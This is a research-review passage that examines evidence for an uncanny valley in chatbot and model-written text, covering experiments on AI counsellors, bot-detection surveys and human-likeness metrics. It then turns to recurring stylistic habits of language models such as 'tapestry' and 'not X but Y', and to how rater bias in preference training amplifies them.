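The paper has "uncanny valley" in its title, but its experiment did not measure eeriness or discomfort, as Jang and colleagues acknowledge. Low intimacy isn't the same as unease. The chatbot that disclosed nothing scored about as low on intimacy as the one that disclosed a great deal, and a chatbot that recites facts about exam stress isn't obviously eerie.

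The peak also depends on which students the researchers counted. Jang and colleagues removed 21 participants, all from the condition with the robot picture and low disclosure, where the peak lies. An unusual number of responses in that condition had come in within a short time, and these participants differed from the rest of the sample even before they met Cure. Those are reasonable grounds for suspicion. A link-rotation service was supposed to send equal numbers to each version, yet this condition had 52 participants before the removal and the others had between 30 and 34. Someone may have shared the direct link. But the researchers had not preregistered the study by publishing their plans in advance, so outsiders can't tell whether they chose the exclusion rule before seeing the ratings.

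Removing the 21 students could have affected this result. The 31 who remained in that condition gave an average intimacy rating of 4.21. If the removed students had averaged about 2.3, including them would have lowered the condition's average to 3.45, the same as high disclosure, and there would have been no peak. That seems unlikely, because 2.3 is well below the average in any of the six conditions, but a smaller drop could still have made the peak statistically uncertain. Jang and colleagues include an appendix with an analysis that keeps the 21 students, but they don't mention its outcome in the article itself.

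Another problem is that low and high disclosure differ in more than depth. Cure talked about other people's feelings at low disclosure and its own at high disclosure. Jang and colleagues did this to keep the counselling content the same, but list it as a possible confound. The high version also gave Cure an invented past, and nobody asked the students whether they felt deceived. A student could dislike "I have also felt held back" because software has no career or exams to be held back in, without objecting to a machine that expresses concern.

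Their ratings suggest that many did not believe Cure. In a separate check, 41 adults who read all three versions attributed more experience to Cure as the disclosure deepened. But in the main experiment, students rated the robotic Cure as less human at high disclosure than at low (3.26 against 4.24). Students who took its feelings at face value should have found it more human, so the drop looks more like disbelief than distress at glimpsing a mind.

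Students knew that Cure was an AI whichever picture they saw, so if a belief about machines caused the clash, replacing the robot with a photograph of a woman shouldn't have removed it. Averaged over all levels of disclosure, they also rated Cure as less human-like with the photograph than with the robot picture (3.09 against 3.54) and less authentic (3.40 against 3.86). A stock photograph may have looked fake on an AI counsellor, and a counsellor that already looked fake may have gained more from talking about itself. The experiment used only one picture of each kind, so it can't show whether the results depend on human and robotic appearances in general or on these two images.

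The experiment's most important limitation for understanding prose is that every student saw a picture. Many chatbots have no picture, and the experiment doesn't show whether readers would respond to text alone as they did to the robot or to the woman.

### Sympathy that feels cold

Interviews with chatbot users fill part of this gap. In *When AI feels more human* (Armagan-Bogatekin, 2026), 33 Turkish speakers who also knew English chatted with ChatGPT for about five minutes in each language. They asked in Turkish for help with stress before a deadline, and in English for help with motivation. Research assistants then interviewed them. One participant laughed at ChatGPT's assurances that it understood and was trying to help, and said, "I can still feel the coldness of those words." The participant explained that nothing could replace the warmth of looking into a person's eyes.

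This participant felt no warmth in ChatGPT's warm words, a reaction closer to disbelief than to fear that ChatGPT might have feelings. Armagan-Bogatekin labelled 41 passages in the interviews "uncanny valley", but the label also covered complaints that replies were mechanical or rigid, and a rigid reply may be dull without being unsettling. Armagan-Bogatekin uses the term as an analogy and does not claim to have found the classical effect.

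Some participants wanted more human warmth from ChatGPT. One had told it to talk like a psychotherapist, without headings or bullet points. Another had asked it to talk like a friend, and found its English more sincere because it wrote "gotcha" instead of "I understand". Both expressions claim the same understanding, so the claim alone can't explain why one seemed more sincere. The difference may lie in how formulaic each sounds.

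*On the relationship between mind perception and social support of chatbots* (Lee and Hahn, 2024) links such reactions to what users believe about the chatbot. In this experiment in Seoul, 137 people told a scripted chatbot called Allen about a stressful event in one of their relationships. Allen asked everyone the same questions, but it added advice for one group and expressions of understanding and encouragement for another. Participants then rated how effective its messages were. Lee and Hahn asked them directly whether Allen could think or feel. They also tested for a less conscious belief in its mind with a cartoon in which Allen receives a gift it doesn't want and tells a white lie.

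Emotional support made Allen's messages seem less effective to participants who did not attribute a mind to it on the cartoon test, but advice did not. Participants who said outright that Allen had a mind found both kinds of support more helpful. Lee and Hahn measured these beliefs without changing them, so liking the conversation may have made people more likely to see a mind in Allen.

Gray and Wegner found the most unease where people perceived the most feeling, but in the Seoul study, the people who perceived a mind were the most satisfied. Both results can be true, since a user could find a chatbot both helpful and unnerving. But they suggest that disbelief is the more likely reason for complaints about a chatbot's sympathy, at least in short exchanges about everyday stress.

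### Measuring how human a text sounds

To study such language in large collections of text, researchers need a measure that doesn't require an interview. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, proposed one called HumT, short for "human-like tone". It uses GPT-2, an early language model, to estimate whether a text sounds more like something a person said or something an "it" said. For a text s, the score is

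HumT(s) = ln [ (P("He said s") + P("She said s")) / P("It said s") ]

where P is the probability that GPT-2 gives to the whole phrase. The score for "Hello!" is above zero, because people say hello more often than things do. Computer code scores below zero. The calculation uses only the first 300 characters of a text. Four annotators who judged whether sample texts sounded human agreed well with one another, and the texts they labelled human-like had higher scores on average.

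Cheng and colleagues applied HumT to five collections in which people or automated raters had chosen among several model answers to the same request. In all five, the preferred answers sounded slightly less human. The gap was widest in PRISM, a collection of conversations with 1,500 people from 75 countries, often about religion, politics and other contested subjects. There, the preferred answers averaged 0.04 and the others 0.08, which makes the preferred answers about 4% less human-like. The exception was greetings such as "hello", where people seemed to prefer the more human-like answer, though the difference was not statistically significant.

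A gap of 4% is easy to detect in a large collection, but a designer can learn little from it about any single answer. The gap may also have little to do with pretended feelings, since human-like answers often contain padding such as "Happy to help!" and a reader in a hurry may just want the information. Cheng and colleagues trained a model to sound less human and asked people to compare its answers with those of the original. People preferred the retrained model's answers 40% of the time and the original's 36%, a difference that chance could explain.

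In comments explaining their choices, some annotators liked the original model for being friendly and personable, while others preferred the new one for getting to the point. A few objected that the original model expressed feelings it couldn't have. One disliked it when AI apologized "since they do not feel things", and another when AI programs "pretend to care about things they can't physically care about". These comments are direct evidence that some readers reject such phrases because they don't believe them. They don't show how common the reaction is, and the annotators described dislike rather than eeriness.

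HumT alone can't separate claims of feeling from ordinary chattiness, because its score rises with pronouns, especially "I", and with signs of warmth. "I'm grieving with you" and "I'm off to lunch" both sound like a person, but only the first offers sympathy. A study of apparent feelings in text would have to count such claims separately. Cheng and colleagues also note that their collections cover general-purpose use, and that people prefer more empathetic language when they want emotional support.

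### Two replies to a bereaved user

Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her father died last week and that the house is too quiet. The chatbot might reply, "I'm so sorry about your father. I've known that silence too, and my heart aches with you. The evenings can be the hardest part." Or it might reply, "I'm so sorry about your father. Many people notice that silence after losing a parent, and it can hurt a great deal. The evenings can be the hardest part."

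The replies differ only in the middle sentence, where the model either claims to share the grief or talks about people who have lost a parent. "I've known that silence" is false whatever one thinks about machine minds, because a language model has never lived in a house with a father. "My heart aches" is harder to assess, but a reader who thinks machines feel nothing won't believe it. Both replies begin with "I'm so sorry", which many readers would probably accept as a courtesy, though at least one of Cheng and colleagues' annotators did not.

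The mind perception account predicts that the woman will find the claim of fellow feeling eerier than the sentence about other people if she thinks a chatbot wrote it, but not if she thinks a friend did. A friend who had also lost a parent might even do better with the more personal reply. Lee and Hahn's results suggest that the claim would bother mainly those chatbot users who don't sense a mind behind it. The counselling experiment compared much the same two kinds of sentence, and its students preferred the sentence about other people from the robot and the personal claim from the photographed woman.

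If a model's developer has promised candour, the model should not claim to share the woman's feelings, even if she finds the claim comforting. A comforting claim may do more harm than an eerie one, since she has no reason to doubt it. Jang and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own result, warning that a human face may make simulated feelings more credible. The reply about other people acknowledges her loss without making the false claim or adding a disclaimer. A reply that began by explaining that language models have no feelings would turn the conversation from her father to the software.

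## Experiments that looked for an uncanny valley in model-written text

A chatbot can unsettle people without producing an uncanny valley, because Mori's curve requires liking to drop and then recover. If people like a text less the odder it is, there is no recovery. A few researchers have looked for the valley in chatbot conversations and model-written posts, and two studies reported finding it. Both found that people rated some text lower than other text, which is a much weaker result than a valley.

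### What would count as a valley

Researchers who study robots and animated faces have proposed minimum standards for claiming an uncanny valley. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani, 2025) summarises two sets. Lay and colleagues ask for at least five levels between artificial and human, and Kätsyri and colleagues ask for at least three. Both teams want people to rate how human each example seems, rather than relying on the designer's intentions. Lay's team also asks for a direct measure of eeriness, since people dislike many things they don't find eerie. The ratings must then dip in the upper half of the human-likeness range, enough to depart significantly from a straight line.

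To test for an uncanny valley in text, a researcher might use five messages telling a customer that a parcel is late, ordered from most mechanical to most human. The first gives only a tracking number and a date, the second is a form letter, and the last comes from a person at the depot. If there is a valley, readers will be at ease with the form letter, find an almost human message eerie, and be at ease again with the message from the depot. Without the mechanical messages, the researcher couldn't distinguish a valley from a steady rise in comfort as the messages become more human. The human message is needed to show that readers' comfort returns.

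Alipour and colleagues cite Mathur and Reichling's 2016 study of robot faces as a good example. In separate experiments, participants rated how human each face looked and how likeable or creepy it seemed, and the ratings formed a valley. Other participants then decided how much of $100 in virtual money to entrust to each robot, and they entrusted less to the robots in the valley.

Thaler, Schlögl and Groth (2021), in *Agent vs. Avatar*, showed 215 people short videos of six animated characters. Average eeriness was about 3.2 out of 7 for the three least human characters and 3.67 for the most human one. But even that character scored only 3.44 out of 7 for humanness, so the experiment can't show whether eeriness would fall again for more human characters, as an uncanny valley predicts, or keep rising.

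Thaler and colleagues used an established eeriness questionnaire that would cause problems if used to rate prose. People place a character on scales between two opposed words, and in several pairs, such as "bland–uncanny" and "boring–shocking", dullness is the opposite of eeriness. Someone who finds a condolence letter both bland and eerie can't record that on such a scale, and may choose the middle.

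Graded levels are also harder to make for text. Honda and colleagues could blend a robot's face with a person's in any proportion, but paragraphs can't be blended this way. *Dehumanizing Machines*, a 2025 study, offers a possible substitute. Participants highlighted the words that made an AI-written text seem humanlike, rated how humanlike the whole text was, and rewrote it to seem less so. Repeating the rewriting could produce a series of versions with much the same content. Human likeness in text may still not be a single quantity. Typing errors, warmth and a mention of lunch can all make a message seem more human, but a reader may like one and dislike another.

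### Chatbots before ChatGPT

Two studies from 2019 looked for an uncanny valley in chatbots that were much less capable than today's. One of them, *In the shades of the uncanny valley* (Ciechanowski, Przegalinska and colleagues, 2019), compared text chatbots with one that had an avatar, and recorded users' bodily responses as well as their opinions. It found less sign of an uncanny valley with text alone, which suggests that giving a chatbot a face can add to people's unease. The result doesn't show that text can't cause the effect, because the study didn't compare more and less humanlike wording.

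In *Help! Is My Chatbot Falling into the Uncanny Valley?*, Skjuve, Haugstveit and colleagues (2019) used only text. Twenty-eight people in Norway made small talk in English with "Ann" on Slack for about 15 minutes. Ann was one of the researchers for half of them and Mitsuku, a chatbot that had won several prizes for humanlike conversation, for the rest. A researcher copied Mitsuku's replies into Slack and changed the one or two per session that would have revealed it was a chatbot. The team told half of each group the truth about Ann and misled the others.

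Skjuve and colleagues expected the deception to make Ann seem uncanny by blurring the line between human and machine. If they were right, the two groups they misled should have given the lowest ratings for pleasantness and affinity. The table shows the average ratings.

| Ann was | Participants believed Ann was | Pleasantness (1–10) | Human likeness (1–5) | Affinity (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 4.00 | 2.47 | 3.32 |
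| Chatbot | Human | 5.71 | 2.52 | 3.25 |
| Human | Chatbot | 7.71 | 3.80 | 4.00 |
| Human | Human | 7.29 | 3.38 | 2.96 |

The human whom participants took for a chatbot got the highest score on all three measures. Participants rated conversations with the real human as significantly more pleasant, whatever they believed about their partner, and belief alone had no significant effect on any rating. In written comments, most who had talked to Mitsuku described its answers as strange, often because they were cryptic or irrelevant. One called the conversation "messy and annoying". Unlike Fowler, who complained about prose that makes perfect sense, this participant was complaining about a partner who doesn't follow what you say.

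With seven people in each condition, the experiment could detect only very large effects. Skjuve and colleagues also didn't ask participants about eeriness. They based the affinity score on ratings of how friendly, likable, comfortable and warmhearted Ann was, but someone can lack warmth without being uncanny. They reasoned that any valley must lie between Mitsuku and a human, but they had no conversation partner at that level and relied on participants' false beliefs to create one. Their study is therefore more a test of category ambiguity than of Mori's curve, and a weak one, because someone who believes a false story may not feel any doubt.

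### Posts that readers took for a bot's

Five years later, language models could write social media posts that many readers accepted as human. In *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues, 2024), 1,095 people, most of them born in the United States, each read two discussion threads. The threads came from an earlier experiment in which people talked with bots running on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, all now old models. Each thread had an opening post and five replies, and participants clicked on every reply they thought a bot had written.

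They were right 42% of the time, worse than a coin toss. They mostly erred by mistaking bots' posts for people's. Bots had written 2,566 of the 3,025 posts in the earlier experiment. If the survey had a similar mix, someone who called every reply a bot's would have scored about 85%. The 42% therefore reflects a habit of assuming posts are human as well as the difficulty of telling bots from people.

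After labeling the replies in each thread as human or bot, participants rated how comfortable they had felt with each group, from 1 ("very uncomfortable") to 5 ("very comfortable"). They were less comfortable with the replies they had labeled as bot. Radivojevic and colleagues interpreted this as an uncanny valley in text, and concluded that people feel uncomfortable when reading model-written posts even though they are bad at identifying them.

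The order of the questions makes that conclusion unsafe. Suppose a participant clicks on a cheerful reply that ends in three hashtags and then reports feeling uncomfortable. The reply may have felt creepy, which led the participant to suspect a bot. Or the participant may have decided from the hashtags that a bot wrote it, and felt uncomfortable about bots joining a political discussion. The survey answers would be the same either way, so they can't show whether the text or the bot label caused the unease.

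The difference in comfort remained when Radivojevic and colleagues analyzed only the replies that participants had labelled correctly, and also among the 54 people who had sorted at least one whole thread without a mistake. These checks don't rule out that the labels themselves may have caused the discomfort, because a correct label can do that just as easily as a wrong one.

The participants' mistakes are more informative, because many model-written replies passed as human and so counted toward the comfort rating for human posts, which was the higher of the two. If the wording itself caused unease, these replies should have lowered that rating. Researchers could check whether comfort with supposedly human posts fell as the number of undetected bots among them rose, but Radivojevic and colleagues report no such analysis. A new study could also ask about comfort before mentioning bots.

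The size of the effect is also unclear. The researchers give no average comfort scores, only test statistics, including a very large t of 70.2. A t-statistic measures how hard it is to attribute a difference to chance, so even a large one could mean either that the supposed bots distressed readers or that they left them slightly less at ease. The regression tables also include an unexplained category of 0, although the scale began at 1. The zeros may stand for missing answers, since people who didn't think any reply came from a bot weren't shown the question about bots. If those zeros were included in the averages, they would have made people look less comfortable with bots than they were.

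Even clean ratings would have given only two data points, one for supposed humans and one for supposed bots. Showing an uncanny valley also requires a third point, for something more mechanical that readers find less eerie than the bots.

### A bot told to be "human but not quite"

Kishnani (2025) tried to put a chatbot in the uncanny valley for *The Uncanny Valley*, a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that shares its title with Mori's essay. Kishnani recruited 60 people, mainly by inviting MIT graduate students. Each had a five-minute text chat with either Kishnani or one of two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Kishnani told one version to converse "like you are human but not quite" and to be in the uncanny valley, and told the other to act human and claim human senses.

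Participants then filled in the Godspeed questionnaire, developed for judging robots. It has five scales, each scored from 1 to 5, including "animacy", which is how alive the partner seems.

| | "Uncanny" bot | Human-like bot | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphism | 2.20 | 3.26 | 3.38 |
| Animacy | 2.64 | 3.45 | 3.58 |
| Likeability | 3.37 | 4.07 | 4.13 |
| Perceived intelligence | 3.07 | 3.62 | 3.94 |
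| Perceived safety | 2.80 | 2.88 | 2.82 |

The "uncanny" bot scored significantly lower on the combined scales than either of the other two, which did not differ reliably from each other. Kishnani took this as strong evidence that the uncanny valley extends to text.

The ratings fit an upward slope at least as well as a valley. With anthropomorphism as Mori's horizontal axis and likeability as the vertical one, likeability rises from 3.37 to 4.07 and 4.13 as anthropomorphism rises from 2.20 to 3.26 and 3.38. Participants liked their partner more the more human it seemed. The three conditions could have shown a dip if participants had liked the middle one least, but they liked the least human partner least. A valley might still exist if people would have preferred an openly mechanical bot to the "uncanny" one, but Kishnani did not test a mechanical bot.

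The questionnaire has no eeriness scale either. The closest measure is perceived safety, which Kishnani describes as covering how secure and comfortable people felt, and its averages differ by at most 0.08. People found the "uncanny" bot less human, less intelligent and less likeable, but felt about as safe with it as with a person. They also rated its likeability above the middle of the scale, which would be surprising if it revolted them.

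The bot was told to be uncanny, and that instruction may explain its lower scores without any uncanny valley. Such an instruction tests the model's idea of uncanniness, and GPT-4o evidently took the word to mean mysterious. One chat opened with "It's curious you're here. What strange thoughts could we possibly exchange today?" Participants described the bot's language as flowery, formal and poetic, and a computer analysis of the chats picked out words such as "cosmic" and "existence". People would probably also like a person less for making small talk this way. None of the 20 people who talked to the bot thought it was human, so it was not close to passing for one.

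The human in the comparison was also unusual. Of the 20 people who chatted with Kishnani, 12 thought they were talking to an AI. Kishnani avoided revealing anything personal, and participants noticed that their partner asked question after question, used words like "albeit" and replied at odd intervals. The bots' replies were delayed to match Kishnani's typing speed of 43 words a minute, so a 50-word reply could take about 70 seconds. A relaxed stranger willing to share personal details might have scored higher than either bot, which would have changed the right-hand end of the curve.

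Six of the 20 people (30%) who talked to the human-like bot took it for a person. Kishnani's abstract gives 40% as the share of people who mistook GPT for a human, but in the detailed results 40% is the share who correctly recognised Kishnani as human. Participants 47 to 60 were all in the "uncanny" condition, so if people took part in numerical order, most of that group came last. A late change in recruitment or software would then have affected only the results for the "uncanny" bot.

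Kishnani's second experiment came closer to meeting the standards for a valley, but it used pictures rather than text. It had five levels of portrait, from photographs of real people to images a model made when asked for the uncanny valley, and 56 people ranked them by strangeness. The images meant to be uncanny ranked strangest in every set, and the real photographs usually ranked least strange. Here too, the instruction to be uncanny may have produced images that were merely odd, and the experiment included no cartoons or other simple figures to represent Mori's first peak.

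### Odd text and almost human text

Research on other kinds of machine can't fill these gaps. Alipour and colleagues reviewed 53 studies that measured both uncanniness and trust, or something close to trust such as credibility. Two used chatbots, and none of the 53 relied on text alone, by the review's count of formats. In 42, participants looked at or listened to recorded material, or read transcripts, without interacting with a machine in real time.

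The review's findings on trust are mixed even for robots and avatars. Of the 41 studies that tested the connection, 17 reported that uncanniness directly affected trust, 24 reported an indirect or conditional effect, and 10 found no effect. Some studies reported both kinds of effect. Seven other studies tried to examine the valley but did not produce one. In one study of robot faces, younger and middle-aged adults showed a valley, but among people aged 60 to 87, trust and liking rose steadily with human likeness. An uncanny valley in text could also vary among readers, so an experiment on students alone would not settle whether one exists.

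The review covers only work available by October 2024, but later studies don't seem to include the missing experiment. The 2026 study of an AI counsellor put a picture beside every message and did not measure eeriness. *The Text Uncanny Valley* (2026) tested how accurately language models find information in a text, which has nothing to do with unease. In three model families, accuracy fell when the text was partly broken up and rose again when it was uniformly fragmented.

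The experiments so far support the modest claim that people enjoy a conversation less when their partner's replies are irrelevant or needlessly strange. The deviation account predicts this without any valley, because such replies are far from the familiar pattern of small talk. Nobody has shown that text produces the rest of Mori's curve, in which readers are at ease with plainly mechanical writing, uneasy with almost human writing, and at ease again with human writing. The tests have been too small or too indirect to rule the valley out.

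People may not always like text more when it sounds more human. Kishnani's participants preferred the more human partners, but the preferred answers in Cheng and colleagues' collections sounded slightly less human than the rejected ones. The two results could come from different parts of one curve relating liking to human likeness, or they could reflect different purposes, since someone making small talk may want company while someone asking for a recipe may want only the recipe.

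Adding a plain, obviously automatic bot to Kishnani's design would help distinguish a valley from a slope, if participants rated eeriness directly. The almost human bot would also need different instructions. It should be told to sound like an ordinary person, and should fall a little short, because a bot told to be strange can be eerie however human it sounds.

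## Recurring habits of wording and how training produces them

Fowler could not always name what made a post seem machine-written, but linguists can often find a likely cause by counting, because models use some words and constructions far more than people do. Most of this research consists of counts, which can't show whether a habit unsettles anyone.

For *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024), Reinhart, Markey and colleagues took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of thousands of human texts, from podcast transcripts to academic papers. They gave the first passage to six models, asked for another 500 words in the same style, and compared the results with the second passage. Each model therefore had the writer's subject and genre, and a sample of the prose to imitate.

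The table gives some of the differences for GPT-4o, a model from 2024, with invented examples.

| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate relative to people's |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "Leaning on the rail, she waited" | 5.3 |
| "That" clause as subject | "That she resigned surprised nobody" | 2.6 |
| Nominalization, a noun made from a verb or adjective | "the development of the plan" | 2.1 |
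| Paired words or phrases | "clear and simple rules" | 1.9 |
| Passive that names no agent | "The window was broken" | about 0.5 |

The result is dense, noun-heavy prose. A participial clause adds an idea without showing how it relates to the main one, and a nominalization can leave out who did what. Both are normal in academic writing, but the models kept to this style even when they had informal speech to imitate.

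GPT-4o also used "camaraderie" at 162 times the human rate and "tapestry" at 155 times, with "tapestry" appearing in 23% of its passages. Reinhart and colleagues point out that such words are normal in fiction but stand out elsewhere. That fits the deviation account, but they did not ask readers how the passages felt.

Their comparison does help show when in training the habits appear. Meta released Llama 3 as a base model, trained only to continue text, and as a version with further training. The base models used most features at close to human rates, while the further-trained ones differed much more from those rates. Larger models were no closer to human style than smaller ones. The later training therefore seems responsible, though the comparison can't separate the effects of instruction training from those of preference training.

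Other studies found that models tend to leave out people and specific details. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays written with models had 50% fewer pronouns and 33% more adjectives than essays people wrote themselves. Even when asked for minimal edits, models cut pronouns by 31% to 56%. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found that dates were more typical of human scientific prose, and that models often removed them when asked to improve a text. Readers could well find prose with fewer people and dates "soulless", to use Fowler's word.

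### What editors mark

Editors can identify faults that a word count misses. *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024) uses professional writers' edits to identify faults in model prose. Some are faults of sentence structure, and others concern meaning, such as clichés, needless flourishes and a lack of specific detail. The paper also proposes using the edits to bring models closer to what writers want.

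For *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), researchers turned experts' definitions of "slop", a popular insult for low-quality machine output, into a list of faults. Five professional copy-editors then read news articles and answers to questions. Each editor first judged whether the whole text seemed to be slop, then marked the words that showed a fault on the list. A later meeting showed that the editors disagreed mostly about labelling strategy and terminology, and less about which words to mark.

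Both studies measured quality, so a professional's objection to a cliché doesn't show that the cliché is eerie. The slop researchers also allowed that a text could contain marked faults without seeming to be slop overall. Readers can evidently tolerate some of these habits in a text that otherwise works.

### "Not X but Y"

One of the most mocked habits is denying one thing to assert a grander one, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." The example comes from *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026), which identifies the habit with a figure of speech Cicero used, in which speakers correct themselves for effect. Boggia counted the figure in English texts by people and by three sizes of Anthropic's Claude. The prompts named a genre but not the figure.

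| Genre | People, per 10,000 words | Models, per 10,000 words | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.00 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.89 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 0.28 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.38 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.05 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 | 0.37 |
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 | 0.03 |

The models used this figure of speech about twice as often as people did in speeches, but about a sixth as often in informal answers. People answering questions online often have a real misunderstanding to correct. If both results hold, the models use the figure in the wrong places, and banning it would not make their informal answers more human.

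Boggia acknowledges that neither result is statistically significant after correcting for seven tests. The human speeches also include some by Jefferson and Lincoln. The underuse is especially doubtful. When Boggia checked an Italian version of the detector by hand, 82% of its hits in model text were real, but only 17% in human text were. If the English detector had the same error rates, the figures for informal answers would shrink to about 1.4 for people and 1.1 for models, while the gap in speeches would widen.

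Counting also doesn't distinguish needed corrections from empty ones. *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate them in Mandarin, where the equivalent of "not X but Y" is *bushi X, ershi Y*. Five commercial models from 2026 used the construction at 2.5 to 9.2 times the rate found in a collection of human texts. The researchers then had Claude sort 307 of the models' uses, and audited its labels. Claude checked first whether the sentence said something false or attributed a view to someone who didn't hold it, then whether the context gave any reason to think of X, and finally whether rejecting X told the reader anything new.

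Of the machine uses of "not X but Y", 1.3% were defective and 52.8% were correct but unnecessary. Of 33 human uses, 33.3% were unnecessary. In one answer, a swimmer who has struggled with injury gives a victory speech about remembering not the moment of touching the wall but every morning of the past years. A new champion would naturally think of the finish, so the contrast has a point. Another answer says Lionel Messi's World Cup title came not because he finally won but because he traded twenty-odd years for redemption. This corrects a view nobody held, that the title was only about winning. That may be why the contrast seems hollow, but Peng and colleagues did not test readers' reactions.

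Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring unease in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, because they recorded annoyance. They studied "rather than" in papers on natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds language models. The phrase's frequency rose from 0.13 per 1,000 words in 2019 to 0.99 in 2026. Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 uses as annoying or legitimate, without knowing which papers they came from. One found 1.6% of the 2019 uses annoying and 11.5% of a random sample from 2026. The other found 0% and 8.3%.

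The uses that annoyed readers tended to describe the chosen option favourably and the rejected one unfavourably. Sentences in which authors said they weren't making a stronger claim, such as "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism", were also more likely to annoy. But the two readers rarely objected to the same sentence, with only 19 uses annoying both. Both had expected the newer papers to annoy them more, although they didn't know which papers were new while labelling.

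### Harmless once, tiresome by the eighth time

Zamaraeva and colleagues show how a rare irritation can become a common one. If each use has a probability p of annoying a reader, independently of the others, then a paper with k uses contains at least one annoying use with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

For the more tolerant reader, p = 0.083, so a single use has about an 8% chance of being annoying. The average 2026 paper has eight uses, and a paper with eight has a 50% chance of annoying this reader at least once. The formula assumes that earlier uses don't make later ones more annoying. If they do, the true probability is higher.

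The effect also builds up across texts, even when the wording is so ordinary that nobody would object to it in a single article. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) counted the phrase "one of the most" 2,787 times in a collection of model writing and 870 times in a collection of human writing. Liebergall (2026), in *Your shareholder letter sounds like ChatGPT wrote it*, reports that the magazine *Barron's* found "it's not X, it's Y" in 208 documents in 2025. An analyst who reads fifty of these documents starts to expect the construction, even though an investor who reads only one may like it.

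In this invented paragraph for a town newsletter, a letter precedes each habit:

> (a) The reopening of Millbrook Library is not just a renovation, it's a renewal. (b) Standing proudly in the heart of the town, the building is once again (c) a vibrant tapestry of stories and voices. (d) The transformation of the space reflects a commitment to accessibility and inclusion. (e) There is something here for everyone. (f) And that matters.

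| | Habit | Why it may feel wrong |
|---|---|---|
| a | "Not just X, it's Y" | Nobody had called it just a renovation |
| b | Opening participial clause | Residents know where their library is |
| c | Stock literary words | They suit a novel better than a newsletter |
| d | Four abstract nouns | They hide who did what |
| e | No particulars | The sentence would fit any library |
| f | Short, emphatic ending | Nothing before it has shown why the reopening matters |

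Wang (2026), in *Why Is AI Bad at Writing?*, calls the sixth habit a "mic drop" and complains that Claude puts one everywhere, so that nothing stands out. A plainer version might read:

> Millbrook Library reopened on Monday after eight months of building work. It has a lift now, so people who can't manage the stairs can reach the children's books on the first floor. The roof over the poetry shelves no longer leaks.

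An editor could not have produced the second version by cutting phrases from the first, which didn't mention the lift, the dates or the leak. The first version is competent, and a resident who reads no other newsletters like it might enjoy it, but a county official who receives twenty of them, most using the word "tapestry", probably won't.

### How raters' taste becomes a model's habit

Models can pick up habits that developers never asked for, such as overusing the word "tapestry". *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on preference training, warns that raters have subtle biases that pass easily into the finished model and are often not covered by the criteria developers think to give them. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) argues that one of these, which it calls typicality bias, is a major cause of repetitive output. People find familiar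 text easier to like, so when two answers are equally good, raters tend to choose the one with more typical wording.

The bias enters the model through the reward, the score that training tries to raise. Suppose the reward for an answer y to a request x has two parts:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · ln π_ref(y | x)

The first part is how good the answer really is. In the second part, π_ref(y | x) is the probability the model assigned to the answer before preference training, which measures how typical the answer is. α is the strength of the raters' bias toward familiar answers, and it would be zero if they didn't care about familiarity.

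Preference training raises the reward but also penalizes the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. The number β sets the strength of that penalty. The best compromise is to multiply each answer's old probability by exp(r/β) and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Since exp((α/β) · ln π_ref) is the same as π_ref raised to the power α/β, the new probability π is

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(x, y) / β)

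where ∝ means "in proportion to". If several answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them and makes no difference to their relative chances. Training then just raises their old probabilities to a power greater than 1, which makes the likeliest answer likelier still.

Suppose someone asks for a metaphor about time, and the model has three equally good ones. If α equals β, the power is 2.

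| Metaphor | Before | Squared | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time is a river | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| Time is a thief | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Time is a landlord | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

Each rater may have only slightly preferred the river metaphor, and had no reason to think it a bad choice. But the landlord metaphor is now about half as likely as before, and the chance that two users get the same metaphor has risen from 38% to 50%.

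The formula does not easily explain some of the evidence. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested requests for evenly distributed answers, such as coin tosses, and found that models gave the same option more than 94% of the time. An exactly even distribution stays even when raised to any power, so for the formula to hold, the model must have favored one option beforehand. If it began with a 55 to 45 split between two options, reaching 94% would take a power of about 14, which typicality bias could produce alone only if it were very strong.

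"Tapestry" is also hard to explain, because it is rare in human writing and training towards typical wording should not favour rare words. It may still be the most likely word in some contexts, such as after "a rich", and a sharpened model would then use it nearly every time. That would explain the phrase, but not why the model so often writes the words that lead to it.

### Do raters and reward models like these habits?

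Raters may also like a construction for its own sake. In two sets of preference data from human raters, Zamaraeva and colleagues found that answers containing "rather than" had 1.37 and 1.24 times the odds of winning, after adjusting for length. The odds ratios were 1.09 and 0.99 in two sets judged by models. The researchers also had four reward models score 424 sentences from NLP papers, with and without the "rather than" clause. The models usually scored a sentence higher with the clause. Much of the advantage came from the extra words, but the original sentence also beat a version with a different clause of the same length about 70% of the time.

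Peng and colleagues found something similar in Mandarin. Three of their five reward models clearly preferred "not X, but Y" to the same thought written as "Y, not X", even where the correction was unnecessary. Claude Sonnet 5.5, acting as a judge, favoured keeping "not X, but Y" about equally whether or not the context called for it. It called the sentence about Messi "slightly odd logically" but still preferred it for its passion.

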